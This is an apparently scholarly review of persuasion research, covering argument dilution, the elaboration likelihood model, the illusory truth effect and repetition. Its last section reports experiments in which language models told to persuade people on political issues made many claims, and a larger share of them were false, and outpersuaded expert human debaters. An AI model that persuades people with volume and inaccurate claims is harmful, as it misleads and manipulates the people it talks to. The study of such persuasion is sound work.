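*The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In one, 804 people heard a radio-style version of a real antidepressant advertisement, and for half of them the researchers cut the three seconds that mentioned minor side effects. Listeners who heard the full version rated the drug's side effects as less severe overall. They also recalled slightly more of the serious side effects than the other group did (3.2 against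 2.8), so the minor ones had not distracted them. Across the experiments, the average effect was 0.285.

In another experiment, the researchers printed the serious side effects in large, bold, red type and the minor ones in plain black. Readers rated the drug about as severely as people who had read only the serious side effects. In Anderson's formula, the red type plausibly raised the weight of the serious items until the minor ones hardly counted.

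The question that participants answered may explain some of this. Someone rating the severity of a drug's side effects might reasonably describe the typical one, and averaging is a sensible way to do that. Averaging would be a mistake when deciding whether to take the drug, since a headache doesn't make a stroke less likely. The evidence that people average when making that decision is weaker, because the minor side effects did not directly change how attractive people found the drug. The researchers report only an indirect effect through the severity ratings.

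Attentive readers can also turn against a longer list for reasons other than averaging. Weaver and colleagues point out that a plainly bad argument may make people doubt the speaker's competence, and so doubt his good arguments too. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, model listeners who allow for a speaker's hidden agenda. If a speaker wants to win and offers only weak evidence, a listener can infer that he probably has nothing better. This reasoning is sound, but it applies most clearly when all the arguments are weak, because a weak fourth argument after three strong ones shows at most that the speaker is running out of strong arguments.

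### The dilution effect

Psychologists had already found a related effect, the dilution effect, in which adding irrelevant information to relevant information makes people's predictions less extreme. For example, people might predict lower grades for a student who studies thirty hours a week if they also learn what colour his car is. Researchers have reported the effect in judgements of products, probabilities and, in *The Moral Dilution Effect*, moral character.

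Trying harder does not seem to protect people from dilution. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that people diluted their predictions more when they were accountable for them. Accountable people normally expect to have to justify their judgement to others, much as Chaiken's students expected a discussion. People who take a task more seriously may try to use all the information they are given, including the irrelevant parts. So attentive readers may avoid judging by the number of arguments but still give too much weight to irrelevant ones.

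Explanations of the dilution effect differ on whether it is a mistake in combining evidence. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that irrelevant details in an early study made a person seem less typical of the category used for the prediction. In their account, details that make the person seem more typical could remove or even reverse the effect.

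Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, found the dilution effect in five experiments but attributed it to a different error. An earlier paper, *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, describes the method. Participants looked at simple images and judged how strongly each piece of evidence favoured one possibility over another, so the researchers could compare every judgement with the correct answer. Participants were accurate when they saw relevant and irrelevant evidence together, but overestimated the strength of relevant evidence when they saw it alone. The paper's explanation is that people make inferences about whatever feature is missing. They might, for instance, assume that it points the same way as the evidence they can see.

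If arguments work like this, a reader who sees only a speaker's three best reasons may assume that the rest of his case is just as good. Reading the weaker reasons would correct that overestimate, and the smokers who read all ten would have judged the list more accurately. This remains a conjecture about arguments, because the image experiments had correct answers and the smoking study did not.

It is also uncertain how general the effect is. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, asked 796 people to predict a student's grade average with or without irrelevant information. The effect did not appear in this preregistered replication. The side effects that Sivanathan and Kakkar used were minor but relevant, so this failure doesn't directly contradict their results.

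Weaver and Garcia (2018), in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found that people tend to average when they evaluate one package of information alone and to add when they compare two side by side. In one of their studies, law professors assessed candidates for a faculty post. Adding publications in middle-ranking journals to a publication in a top one lowered the professors' opinion of a candidate they judged alone, but raised it when they compared the candidate with another. It is therefore risky to apply results from one-sided messages to a judge who hears two opponents, because she is comparing them and may give credit for a mediocre extra argument that would have annoyed her in a single speech. A debate also differs from the packages Weaver and Garcia studied, such as CVs, because each side can attack the other's weak points.

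### Objections to the elaboration likelihood model

Much of this evidence relies on the difference between strong and weak arguments, and critics have objected that Petty and Cacioppo define argument strength by how careful readers react. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* reports that O'Keefe compared the finding that strong arguments persuade careful readers better than weak ones to the finding that bachelors are unmarried.

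This objection doesn't defeat the model if researchers use argument strength only to gauge how much people are thinking. The definition doesn't guarantee that the gap between the effects of strong and weak arguments will shrink when people have less reason to care, as it did in the 1981 exam experiment, so that part of the theory could have turned out to be false. But O'Keefe's point still matters to anyone who wants to know in advance whether a new argument will persuade, because the model gives them no way to tell except by running another pretest.

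Other researchers have tried to work out what the pretest measures. In a 1988 study discussed in *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, Areni and Lutz separated how probable a policy's effect is from how desirable it would be. Their participants saw a difference between the strong and weak exam arguments only in desirability. This is plausible because one of the weak arguments was that the exam would make students more anxious. The two raters in *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, however, found the weak arguments worse in both respects. The paper's explanation is that ordinary readers had missed the flaws in probability.

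#### Whether people must choose a route

In his doctoral dissertation, *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff (1985) criticized the model's account of attention. As he read it, people have to choose between examining the arguments and relying on cues, as if they could attend to only one thing at a time. He asked why highly involved people couldn't work harder and use both. He also pointed out that the 1981 experiment showed that involved readers take in more of the message, but gave no evidence that uninvolved readers take in more of the cues.

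Stiff preferred a model by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which people's capacity to process information is limited but grows as a task demands more of them. He compared it with Petty and Cacioppo's model in a meta-analysis of persuasion studies. The effect of supporting evidence on attitudes rose steadily with involvement, as both models predict. The effect of the source's credibility rose with involvement up to a point and then fell. Stiff took this as support for Kahneman's model, because Petty and Cacioppo's suggests a steady fall.

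His reading of the model was stricter than the one in Petty and Cacioppo's 1986 book, where the two routes are ends of a continuum, so a careful reader can still respond to a cue. This answers the objection that the model rules out using both routes, but it makes the model harder to refute, because a continuum is compatible with many mixtures of the two. The curve is not decisive either. Studies in a meta-analysis differ in their topics, sources and audiences as well as in how involved their participants were, and any of these differences could have produced its shape.

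Stiff also expected people's knowledge to affect how much they respond to evidence, but his analysis did not support this. This casts some doubt on Wood and colleagues' finding that better-informed students responded more to strong arguments, although Stiff compared whole studies rather than people within one study.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) objected to the idea, shared by Petty and Cacioppo's theory and Chaiken's, that people are persuaded in two qualitatively different ways. They argued for a single process in which a person draws conclusions from whatever evidence she has. On this view, "an expert supports it" and "grades rose by 31 percent" are both evidence, and an uninvolved reader uses whichever is easier to take in.

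The objection applies to the number of arguments. The number of reasons a speaker gives and the quality of those reasons are both evidence, but the number takes no effort to grasp and the quality takes a lot. A single-process theory would therefore also predict that distracted readers respond to the number and careful readers to the quality. The 1984 results fit both theories, so they can't show which is correct.

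#### Attempts to replicate the interactions

The Elaboration Likelihood Model's central prediction is that the quality of arguments matters more to people who are more involved. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, tested this by separately varying involvement, the probability of a policy's effects and the desirability of those effects. Texts were more persuasive when they promised more desirable effects, but not when they gave better support for the claim that the effects would happen. They found no interaction between involvement and either factor, which agreed with an earlier experiment by the same team.

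Hustinx and colleagues suggest that flaws in probability are harder for readers to see. For example, to weaken the argument that an exam had raised grades by 34 percent, *A Normative And Empirical Approach* added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period. A reader has to notice that the tutorials might have caused the rise. If involved readers often miss a flaw like that, making them care more will not necessarily make them better judges.

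A larger dispute followed in 2016, when Many Labs 3, a collaboration of psychology laboratories, tried and failed to replicate a 1983 finding by Cacioppo, Petty and a colleague that people high in need for cognition distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments. The next year, Petty and two colleagues replied that the replication had departed from the original method and neglected conditions that later research had shown to matter. They then tested some people with a procedure close to the original and others with one like the collaboration's, and found the effect only in the first group.

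This is a better reply than just calling the replication faulty, because Petty's own team also failed to find the effect when it used the critics' procedure. That result also means the effect is sensitive to details of procedure, which makes it harder to apply outside the laboratory. Both teams varied the quality of the arguments and not their number, so their dispute doesn't settle how reliably inattentive readers prefer a longer list.

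## Experiments on repeated statements and repeated arguments

Research on how repetition affects an audience began with trivia. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave students 60 statements on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and asked how certain they were that each was true or false. They chose statements that sounded plausible but that few college students would know anything about, such as that lithium is the lightest of all metals (true) and that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials (false, because it is a rodent).

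The students rated statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated in later sessions, mixed with others that appeared only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose significantly, and ratings of the others did not change. It made no difference whether a repeated statement was true or false.

The statements that were not repeated served as a control. If their ratings had also risen, the students might have become more willing to answer "true" as they got used to the task. The false statements help rule out the possibility that students looked up the answers between sessions, because anyone who did would have lowered their rating of the capybara statement. The experiment was the first demonstration of the illusory truth effect.

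### Why a repeated sentence seems truer

The most common explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person reads or understands something. Someone who has read the capybara sentence once will read it faster the second time. She feels this ease but is less aware that it comes from having seen the sentence two weeks earlier. Because she knows nothing about capybaras, she goes by the feeling when she rates the sentence, and it seems right.

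Ease of processing can be a reasonable cue to truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent, valid argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, add that people learn from experience that fluent statements tend to be true. But repetition makes a sentence easier to read whether or not it is true. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, a preprint, goes further than either paper, arguing that believing repeated statements is rational when their source is usually reliable.

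Several findings fit this account. People rate a statement as truer when the font is easy to read or the speaker is easy to understand, even if the statement is new to them. They also do so when they have encountered only part of the statement before. Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques (2009), in *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments*, describe an experiment in which people who had already seen the words "Statue of Liberty" were more inclined to believe a sentence about the length of the statue's right arm. When researchers taught participants to associate ease with falsehood, the effect reversed. This last result is the most informative because it suggests that people interpret the ease and do not simply like whatever is familiar.

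A newer explanation, the referential theory, is based on how concepts are connected in memory. Most people already connect "student" with "teacher", but not "sailor" with "secretary". Reading a sentence that links two concepts strengthens their connection, so the sentence seems more coherent the next time. Hassan and Barber treat this theory more as an account of where the fluency comes from than as a rival explanation. It also predicts that the repeated sentence has to keep its meaning, so mentioning the same things again in a contradictory way should not help.

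*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* examined how repetition affects a single decision, using a model in which a person accumulates evidence until she has enough to answer. Repetition shortened the time people took to read a question, which fits the fluency account, and biased them towards answering "true". Evidence for "true" also accumulated faster, but this effect appeared only when the analysis included reading time as well as answering time. Some of the truth effect therefore seems to be a bias towards one answer, which need not involve a new opinion about the subject of the statement.

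### How large the effect is

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants. They estimated the effect at g = 0.37 (95 percent interval 0.30 to 0.44), which is small to medium by the usual convention. The estimate from the previous meta-analysis, of 51 studies, was about 0.5.

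The two figures differ mostly because the newer one is corrected for publication bias. If small studies are published mainly when they find an effect, they will report larger effects on average than big studies do. Ye and colleagues found this pattern, and used the relation between a study's precision and its result to estimate what a very precise study would show. Without the correction, their estimate was 0.57, close to the older figure, according to the *Supplementary Information* to their paper. So the effect has probably not shrunk, and the older figure was probably too high. An earlier review had found that 96 percent of studies of the effect reported significant results, which is suspiciously high for a field with many small samples.

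The correction is approximate and becomes less accurate when results vary a lot between studies, as they do here. Ye and colleagues also had to fill in missing standard deviations for 136 of their 366 effect sizes, and the overall estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how they did so. Most of the studies were not preregistered, though effects in studies with a higher risk of bias did not differ significantly from those in the other studies.

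The reported figures imply that true effects vary between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. So in some designs, repetition should do nothing or even make a statement seem less true. The table gives the estimates for the study features that mattered most.

| Feature of the study | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
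| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| At first exposure, people only read or listened | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| At first exposure, people did an unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| At first exposure, people judged whether it was true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| No hint about whether the statement was true | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| Hint at first exposure that it was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
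| Hint at first exposure that it was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

These estimates are not adjusted for one another, so a difference between two rows may partly reflect other differences between the studies. When Ye and colleagues made that adjustment, the first-exposure task and the false hints were still related to the size of the effect. The difference between ordinary statements and headlines was only just significant. Viewing statements for more than five seconds at first exposure was associated with a larger effect, but this result did not hold under every method of filling in the missing data.

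The effect was about the same for true and false statements, online and in the laboratory, and with or without a warning that some of the statements might be false. It also did not differ reliably between statements repeated word for word and statements reworded to make the same point. The estimate for reworded statements was higher (0.63 against 0.36), but it comes from only 16 effect sizes. A persuader who rewords a claim when repeating it probably loses little of the effect.

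How researchers told people that a statement was false also seemed to matter. Correcting people after the first phase, or just before the final ratings, made the effect of repetition strongly negative (−0.90). The effect was −0.21 when people were told that a particular speaker was unreliable, about zero with phrases like "it is unlikely that", and 0.27 with a plain label such as "false". Each estimate rests on 5 to 16 effect sizes, so the order could easily change. Still, the result for corrections suggests that an opponent who explains why a claim is wrong could do more than cancel the benefit of repeating it.

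### Does knowing the answer protect people?

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised truth ratings both for statements participants should have known to be false, such as the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth, and for statements they were not expected to know about. Researchers had assumed for decades that repetition matters only when people don't know the answer.

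They then compared two models of how people answer. In the first, knowledge comes first. A reader searches her memory and answers correctly if she finds what she needs, with probability K. If she doesn't, an easy reading leads her to say "true" with probability F, and if that fails too she guesses "true" with probability G. In the second model fluency comes first, and she searches her memory only if the sentence does not feel easy. For a false statement, the chance of the wrong answer "true" is

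knowledge first: (1 − K) · [F + (1 − F) · G]

fluency first: F + (1 − F) · (1 − K) · G

Invented numbers show where the models part. Suppose G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3.

| False statement | "True" when new | "True" when repeated | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader knows nothing about it (K = 0), either model | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| Reader almost certainly knows it is false (K = 0.9), knowledge first | 5.5% | 6.5% | 1 point |
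| Reader almost certainly knows it is false (K = 0.9), fluency first | 14.5% | 33.5% | 19 points |

The models make the same predictions about obscure statements but different ones about falsehoods that people know well. Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better, and concluded that people can rely on how easy a statement is to process even when they know the right answer.

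*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this, partly because of a technical fault in the knowledge-first formula. F and G appear only together, inside the square brackets, and many pairs of values give the same total. The data therefore can't determine either value, and the original comparison was unfair. The paper repairs the model and also lets knowledge help less with false statements than with true ones. To reject the statement that nocturnal desert animals sleep during the night, a reader has to recall that they sleep during the day and then notice the conflict. Recognising the true version takes only the first step.

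With these changes, the two models did about equally well on data from six earlier papers. The researchers then ran two new experiments with 324 participants, designed to include the case in the lower rows of the table. The first used false statements that people in a pretest had found clearly implausible, and more plausible ones. The results better fit the model in which knowledge comes first.

This is the better test because it covers cases where the theories make different predictions, but it doesn't restore the old assumption. In the knowledge-first model, using the same invented numbers, a reader with a 50% chance of remembering that a statement is false still becomes 5 points more likely to call it true after repetition. Knowledge protects people when it comes to mind, and a fact that most people knew in a pretest won't come to mind every time. Knowing a particular fact may also differ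 from holding a general view. The climate study found that repetition raised belief in sceptical claims even among people who endorsed climate science, who need not have known what was wrong with each claim.

Neither model is very reassuring for someone judging an expert dispute. Her K is close to zero for most of what she hears, and the models make the same prediction when K is that low.

### More repetitions and longer delays

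Most studies compare new statements with ones people have seen once before, but Hassan and Barber repeated statements many more times. In their first experiment, 51 people saw 50 trivia statements between one and nine times each, in random order, and rated how interesting a statement was every time they saw it. A week later, they rated the truth of these statements and 50 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. In a second experiment, 57 people saw statements up to 27 times. All the statements were true, so that nobody would leave with a false belief.

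| Times shown a week earlier | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first showing raised ratings by 0.62 points, and the next 26 together raised them by 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the relation as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the number of showings adds about the same amount, and a logarithmic curve fit individual participants' ratings better than a straight line. But a logarithmic curve through the ratings for new statements and for those shown 27 times would rise by about 0.26 points at the first showing, less than half of the actual gain. Beyond nine showings, none of the differences between conditions was significant.

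The first session was long and dull, and participants in the second experiment took over an hour to complete 443 trials. Only about a third of those who signed up for either study ended up in the analysis. Hassan and Barber suggest that declining attention may have made the effects larger. But the curve has the same shape as in earlier work with fewer repetitions, and an older study with six sessions also found a clear gain only between the first and second.

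A persuader therefore gains most from the first few repetitions of a claim, and further repetition soon adds little. Restating twenty claims once each would help far more than restating one claim twenty times.

The effect of repetition on truth ratings can last beyond the minutes after someone hears a statement. Ye and colleagues estimate it at 0.46 when the ratings follow immediately, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within the week and 0.25 after more than a week. The last estimate has a wide interval, from 0.06 to 0.44, and the adjusted comparisons show no steady decline. Hasher's students still showed the effect after two weeks, and another study found it after months.

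### Judging each statement at first sight

What people do when they first see a statement matters more than the delay. If they judge its truth straight away, the later effect of repetition falls to 0.10, which is not reliably different from zero. This looks like a simple remedy, since it does not require knowing which statements are false. Ye and colleagues offer two explanations. Judging a statement may bring relevant knowledge to mind, so that people can rely on something other than how easy it is to process. They may also store their verdict with the statement and retrieve it later. In the other tasks, people may take a statement as true by default because nothing prompts them to doubt it.

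But Hasher's students also judged the truth of every statement in the first session, and repetition still raised their ratings, probably because the sessions were two weeks apart. Ye and colleagues report that the protection appears when the second rating follows soon after the first, but is gone after about two days. Perhaps people remember for a while that they doubted a statement, and later remember only that they have seen it.

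The remedy may also depend on what people already know. In a study that Hassan and Barber describe, people who fact-checked statements as they read them were less affected by repetition, at least when they had the knowledge the task required. That result doesn't cover the most important case here, someone assessing claims in a field she doesn't know. She can still judge that a claim is unsupported or conflicts with something else the speaker has said, but these experiments do not show how much that would protect her from the effect of repetition.

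In the combined data, warning people beforehand that some statements might be false made no significant difference (0.34 with a warning, 0.44 without). However, one earlier experiment found that such warnings help, and many studies don't mention whether they gave one, so the question is still open.

### From trivia to arguments

Arguments can be good or bad, whereas trivia statements vary only in how plausible they are. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that repetition makes good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less persuasive, while the fluency account predicts that it makes both more persuasive. Moons and colleagues investigated when each prediction holds.

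The experiments used the familiar proposal for a comprehensive exam. In the first, 39 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, learned that either their own university or Miami University was considering the exam. They each read four strong or four weak arguments, for six seconds apiece, mixed with others on the same topic. Immediately afterwards they rated how much they agreed with these four and with four new ones. In the second experiment, 52 students each saw both strong and weak arguments. The table shows how much more the students agreed with arguments they had seen once than with new ones.

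| | First experiment (7-point scale) | Second experiment (6-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Exam elsewhere, strong and weak arguments together | +0.79 | +0.47 |
| Exam at own university, strong arguments | +0.85 | +0.30 |
| Exam at own university, weak arguments | −0.14 | +0.10 |

Students with no stake in the matter agreed more with arguments they had seen before, whether weak or strong. Students who would have to sit the exam agreed more with repeated strong arguments but not reliably more with repeated weak ones, apparently because they noticed the flaws in the weak arguments and this cancelled the benefit of familiarity. Repetition still influenced these students despite their care. In the first experiment, it increased their agreement with strong arguments about as much as it did for the other students.

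#### Separating familiarity from scrutiny

To see whether familiarity still influenced the careful readers, Moons and colleagues borrowed a method from memory research. It assumes that a reader agrees with a strong argument either because she examines it, with probability C, or because, failing that, it feels familiar, with probability F. She agrees with a weak argument only if she does not examine it and it feels familiar. So

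P(agree with strong) = C + F · (1 − C)

P(agree with weak) = F · (1 − C)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C, and dividing the second by (1 − C) gives F. A student who agrees with 80 percent of the strong arguments and 50 percent of the weak ones has C = 0.30 and F = 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71.

In the second experiment, C was 0.16 for students who had no stake in the exam and 0.32 for those who had one. F did not depend on their stake. Repetition raised F from 0.56 to 0.67 but did not change C. On this analysis, caring about an issue makes people more discriminating but does not reduce the effect of familiarity, so the two work against each other when a weak argument is repeated.

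The conclusion is plausible, but the numbers depend on some strong assumptions. One is that anyone who examines a weak argument rejects it, although the arguments' strength only reflects how students in a pretest reacted. Another is that F measures familiarity, as its name suggests. F was already 0.56 for arguments that the students had never seen, which can hardly be due to familiarity, so most of it must be a general readiness to agree. Only the rise of 0.11 can count as an effect of repetition.

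The third experiment dealt with the first of these problems by letting each of 83 students decide which arguments were strong. They read 60 arguments and marked whether they agreed with each one. After a minute's break they went through the list again, and either gave their opinion again or tried to recall their first answer. The second time, students with no stake in the exam accepted 28 percent of the arguments they had originally rejected, compared with 17 percent among students who had a stake. The two groups responded almost identically to the arguments they had originally accepted.

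This experiment had no unrepeated arguments for comparison, so the difference can't be attributed to repetition alone. Students who don't care about an issue may also answer less consistently from one minute to the next. Careful scrutiny weakened the influence of F on judgements of weak arguments but didn't remove it. Together, the studies suggest that careful reading removes most, but possibly not all, of the gain from repeating a weak argument.

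Moons and colleagues used small samples. The first experiment had about ten students in each combination of stake and argument quality, and the key three-way interaction only just reached significance in each of the first two experiments. The pattern appeared in both, though, with different procedures, which is stronger evidence than either p-value. Another limitation is that the students rated how much they agreed with each argument, but never whether the university should introduce the exam. Someone can come to accept that an exam would please some employers and still vote against it.

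Earlier studies of repeated arguments had disagreed. Cacioppo and Petty reported in 1989 that weak arguments lost support when they were repeated, as their theory predicts, while Garcia-Marques and Mackie found in 2001 that messages made of weak arguments gained support. Differences in scrutiny could explain some of this, since people who think about a weak argument when it is repeated find more to dislike, while those who relax find it comfortable. The form of the repetition may matter too. When Claypool and colleagues repeated a whole message three times to people with little interest in the topic, the gap between weak and strong versions narrowed, as if people had stopped paying attention to the content. In the 2009 experiments, which scattered single arguments among others, uninvolved students still distinguished weak arguments from strong ones.

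### When repetition stops helping

Trivia statements don't come from someone trying to persuade the reader, and repetition may work differently when readers recognise such an attempt. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The same sentence, that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations, appeared in the interview one, three, five or seven times. According to the researchers' statistical model, repetition directly made the sentence more believable, but it also made readers see the interview as an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less. This lowered their belief and masked the direct effect.

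The two effects are less certain than the overall result, because the researchers controlled only the number of repetitions. Readers who found the sentence unconvincing for some other reason may have been quicker to suspect the speaker's motives, so their disbelief may have caused part of the suspicion. Still, it makes sense that people who hear a sentence seven times in one interview would question why the speaker is repeating it.

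Research on advertising shows a similar pattern over a longer period. A meta-analysis by Schmidt and Eisend found that attitudes improve over roughly the first ten exposures to an advertisement and then decline. Advertisers call these phases "wearing in" and "wearing out". Another meta-analysis found that liking for neutral, unfamiliar things such as simple images also rises and then falls with exposure, but peaks much later, at about 62 repetitions. Hassan and Barber found no decline in truth ratings after 27 showings, possibly because truth ratings don't fall with repetition or because they had not yet peaked.

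The peak seems to come earlier when the repetition looks deliberate, though these studies differ too much for their numbers to be carried over to a speech or a debate. Ten exposures to an advertisement might be spread over a month of television, often while people are thinking about something else, whereas ten repetitions of one sentence in a ten-minute speech would irritate almost anyone. To get the benefit without the irritation, a persuader could restate a point a few times in different words, which, as far as the evidence goes, works about as well as exact repetition.

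### From single sentences to a contested case

Repeating an isolated sentence makes it seem modestly more true. This illusory truth effect is well established, but a dispute differs from an isolated sentence in several ways.

In a dispute, each repeated claim meets an opposing one, but Ye and colleagues deliberately excluded studies in which the second statement contradicted the first. They also excluded studies that showed a statement several times before the test or asked people how far they agreed with it. Their estimate of 0.37 therefore applies to one earlier exposure to an undisputed sentence. A judge in a debate might hear "the bridge was unsafe" five times and "the bridge was safe" twice. She would become familiar with both sentences, and most familiar with the words "bridge" and "safe".

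The effect may also depend on people seeing repeated and new statements together. In 361 of the 366 comparisons, each participant rated both kinds, so the repeated ones stood out as easier to process. The other five compared a group that saw only repeated statements with a group that saw only new ones. They gave an estimate of 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too wide to show whether the effect occurs without the contrast. If the contrast does matter, a debater gains from repetition only to the extent that he repeats himself more than his opponent does.

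Judges also know something about the speakers. In one experiment that Moons and colleagues describe, participants heard statements from a man who always lied and a woman who always told the truth. When they remembered who had made a statement, they trusted the liar's less, but they still rated his repeated statements as truer than new ones. In the combined data, repetition on average did not help a speaker known to be unreliable. A debater assigned to defend an answer is somewhere between the liar and the truth-teller, since he will say whatever helps his side and some of it will be true.

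The truth-rating studies give reason to expect that repetition will make particular claims seem truer to a judge, especially claims she can't check and didn't assess when she first heard them. They don't measure how often this changes which side she picks as the winner. Someone who knows nothing about capybaras has little to lose by rating a statement about them on a feeling, although Ye and colleagues note that the effect persists when participants have an incentive to be accurate. A verdict also usually depends on several claims and how they fit together. A judge can come to feel that an exam raises grades and still decide that this is irrelevant to the question she was asked.

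## Conversations in which the number of claims was counted

In the experiments on exams and trivia, researchers wrote the messages in advance, so they decided how many arguments each reader would see. In a conversation, a language model writes its messages as it goes, so researchers who want to know whether the number of arguments matters have to count the model's fact-checkable claims afterwards.

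### Eight ways of arguing

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three online experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about a political issue from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with one of 19 language models. The researchers had told the models to persuade participants to agree with the statement. Participants could leave after two turns and had to stop after ten, and the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

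For each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight instructions, chosen at random. It might be told to present plenty of facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, ask about the participant's views before arguing, or just be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving people by 10.6 points. The instruction just to be persuasive moved them by 8.3 points, and appealing to moral values or asking about views first did worse than that.

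The team then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to list every fact-checkable claim in 668,823 messages, which produced 466,769 claims. A version of the same model with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the team counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. To test the method, two professional fact-checkers checked 198 of the messages by hand. Their claim counts correlated with the model's at 0.87, and their accuracy scores at 0.84.

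Those correlations are high, but all 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, and the researchers chose messages with zero to ten claims. The check is therefore less informative about models that make more claims per message. One argument can also contain several claims, so a model that goes from ten claims to twenty-five may only have added detail to the same arguments.

### The price of one more claim

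Models were more persuasive under instructions that led them to make more claims. Each additional claim per conversation was associated with a gain in persuasion of 0.30 points (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.38). The researchers compared averages for the eight instructions rather than individual conversations because they had assigned the instructions at random. In individual conversations, an interested participant might both draw out more claims and be easier to persuade, which would make the claims look more effective than they were.

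Randomising the instruction does not randomise the number of claims, though. The instruction to use facts also told the model to choose information the participant was unlikely to know, explain it with analogies and answer common misconceptions. Any of these could make the model more persuasive, and the slope of 0.30 for the number of claims would include their effect.

Another result from the same experiments suggests that the number of claims explains only part of a conversation's persuasive effect. The team trained a separate model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, had the persuader write at least twelve candidates at each turn, and sent the one with the best prediction. With two open-source models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion and 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points, so the selection must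 have improved the replies in some other way, perhaps by picking better claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75 percent among models that AI companies had trained for general use. It was the best single predictor they found. Adapting the argument to the individual participant added less than half a point to the persuasive effect.

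### More claims, more of them false

Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when the researchers told them to use facts.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

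GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts and fewer than ten under the other instructions. At the accuracy rates in the table, that is roughly sixteen true claims and ten false ones per conversation, compared with roughly eight true and two false under the other instructions.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and got 29.7 percent of them wrong, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent.

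The false claims may have helped to persuade people, or they may only have been a by-product of trying to say more. The researchers tested this by telling one model to use made-up information. It was no more persuasive than when it was given the ordinary instruction to use facts, but the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. The comparison across conditions is better evidence. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. False claims seem to have been about as persuasive as true ones, and models that tried to say more produced more of both.

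### Against debaters, canvassers and the public

The 2025 paper predicted that AI might exceed even elite human persuaders, because it can produce so much information so quickly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The three experiments on attitudes used much the same design as before, except that the conversation partner might be a person, and participants were not told whether it was. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, all instructed to lead with information.

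The table shows how far each group of people moved participants' attitudes, compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Number | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Crowd workers who did best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 |
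| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could earn bonuses for beating the AI. They were then coached by practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching they were about 1 point more persuasive, which was not a significant improvement, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

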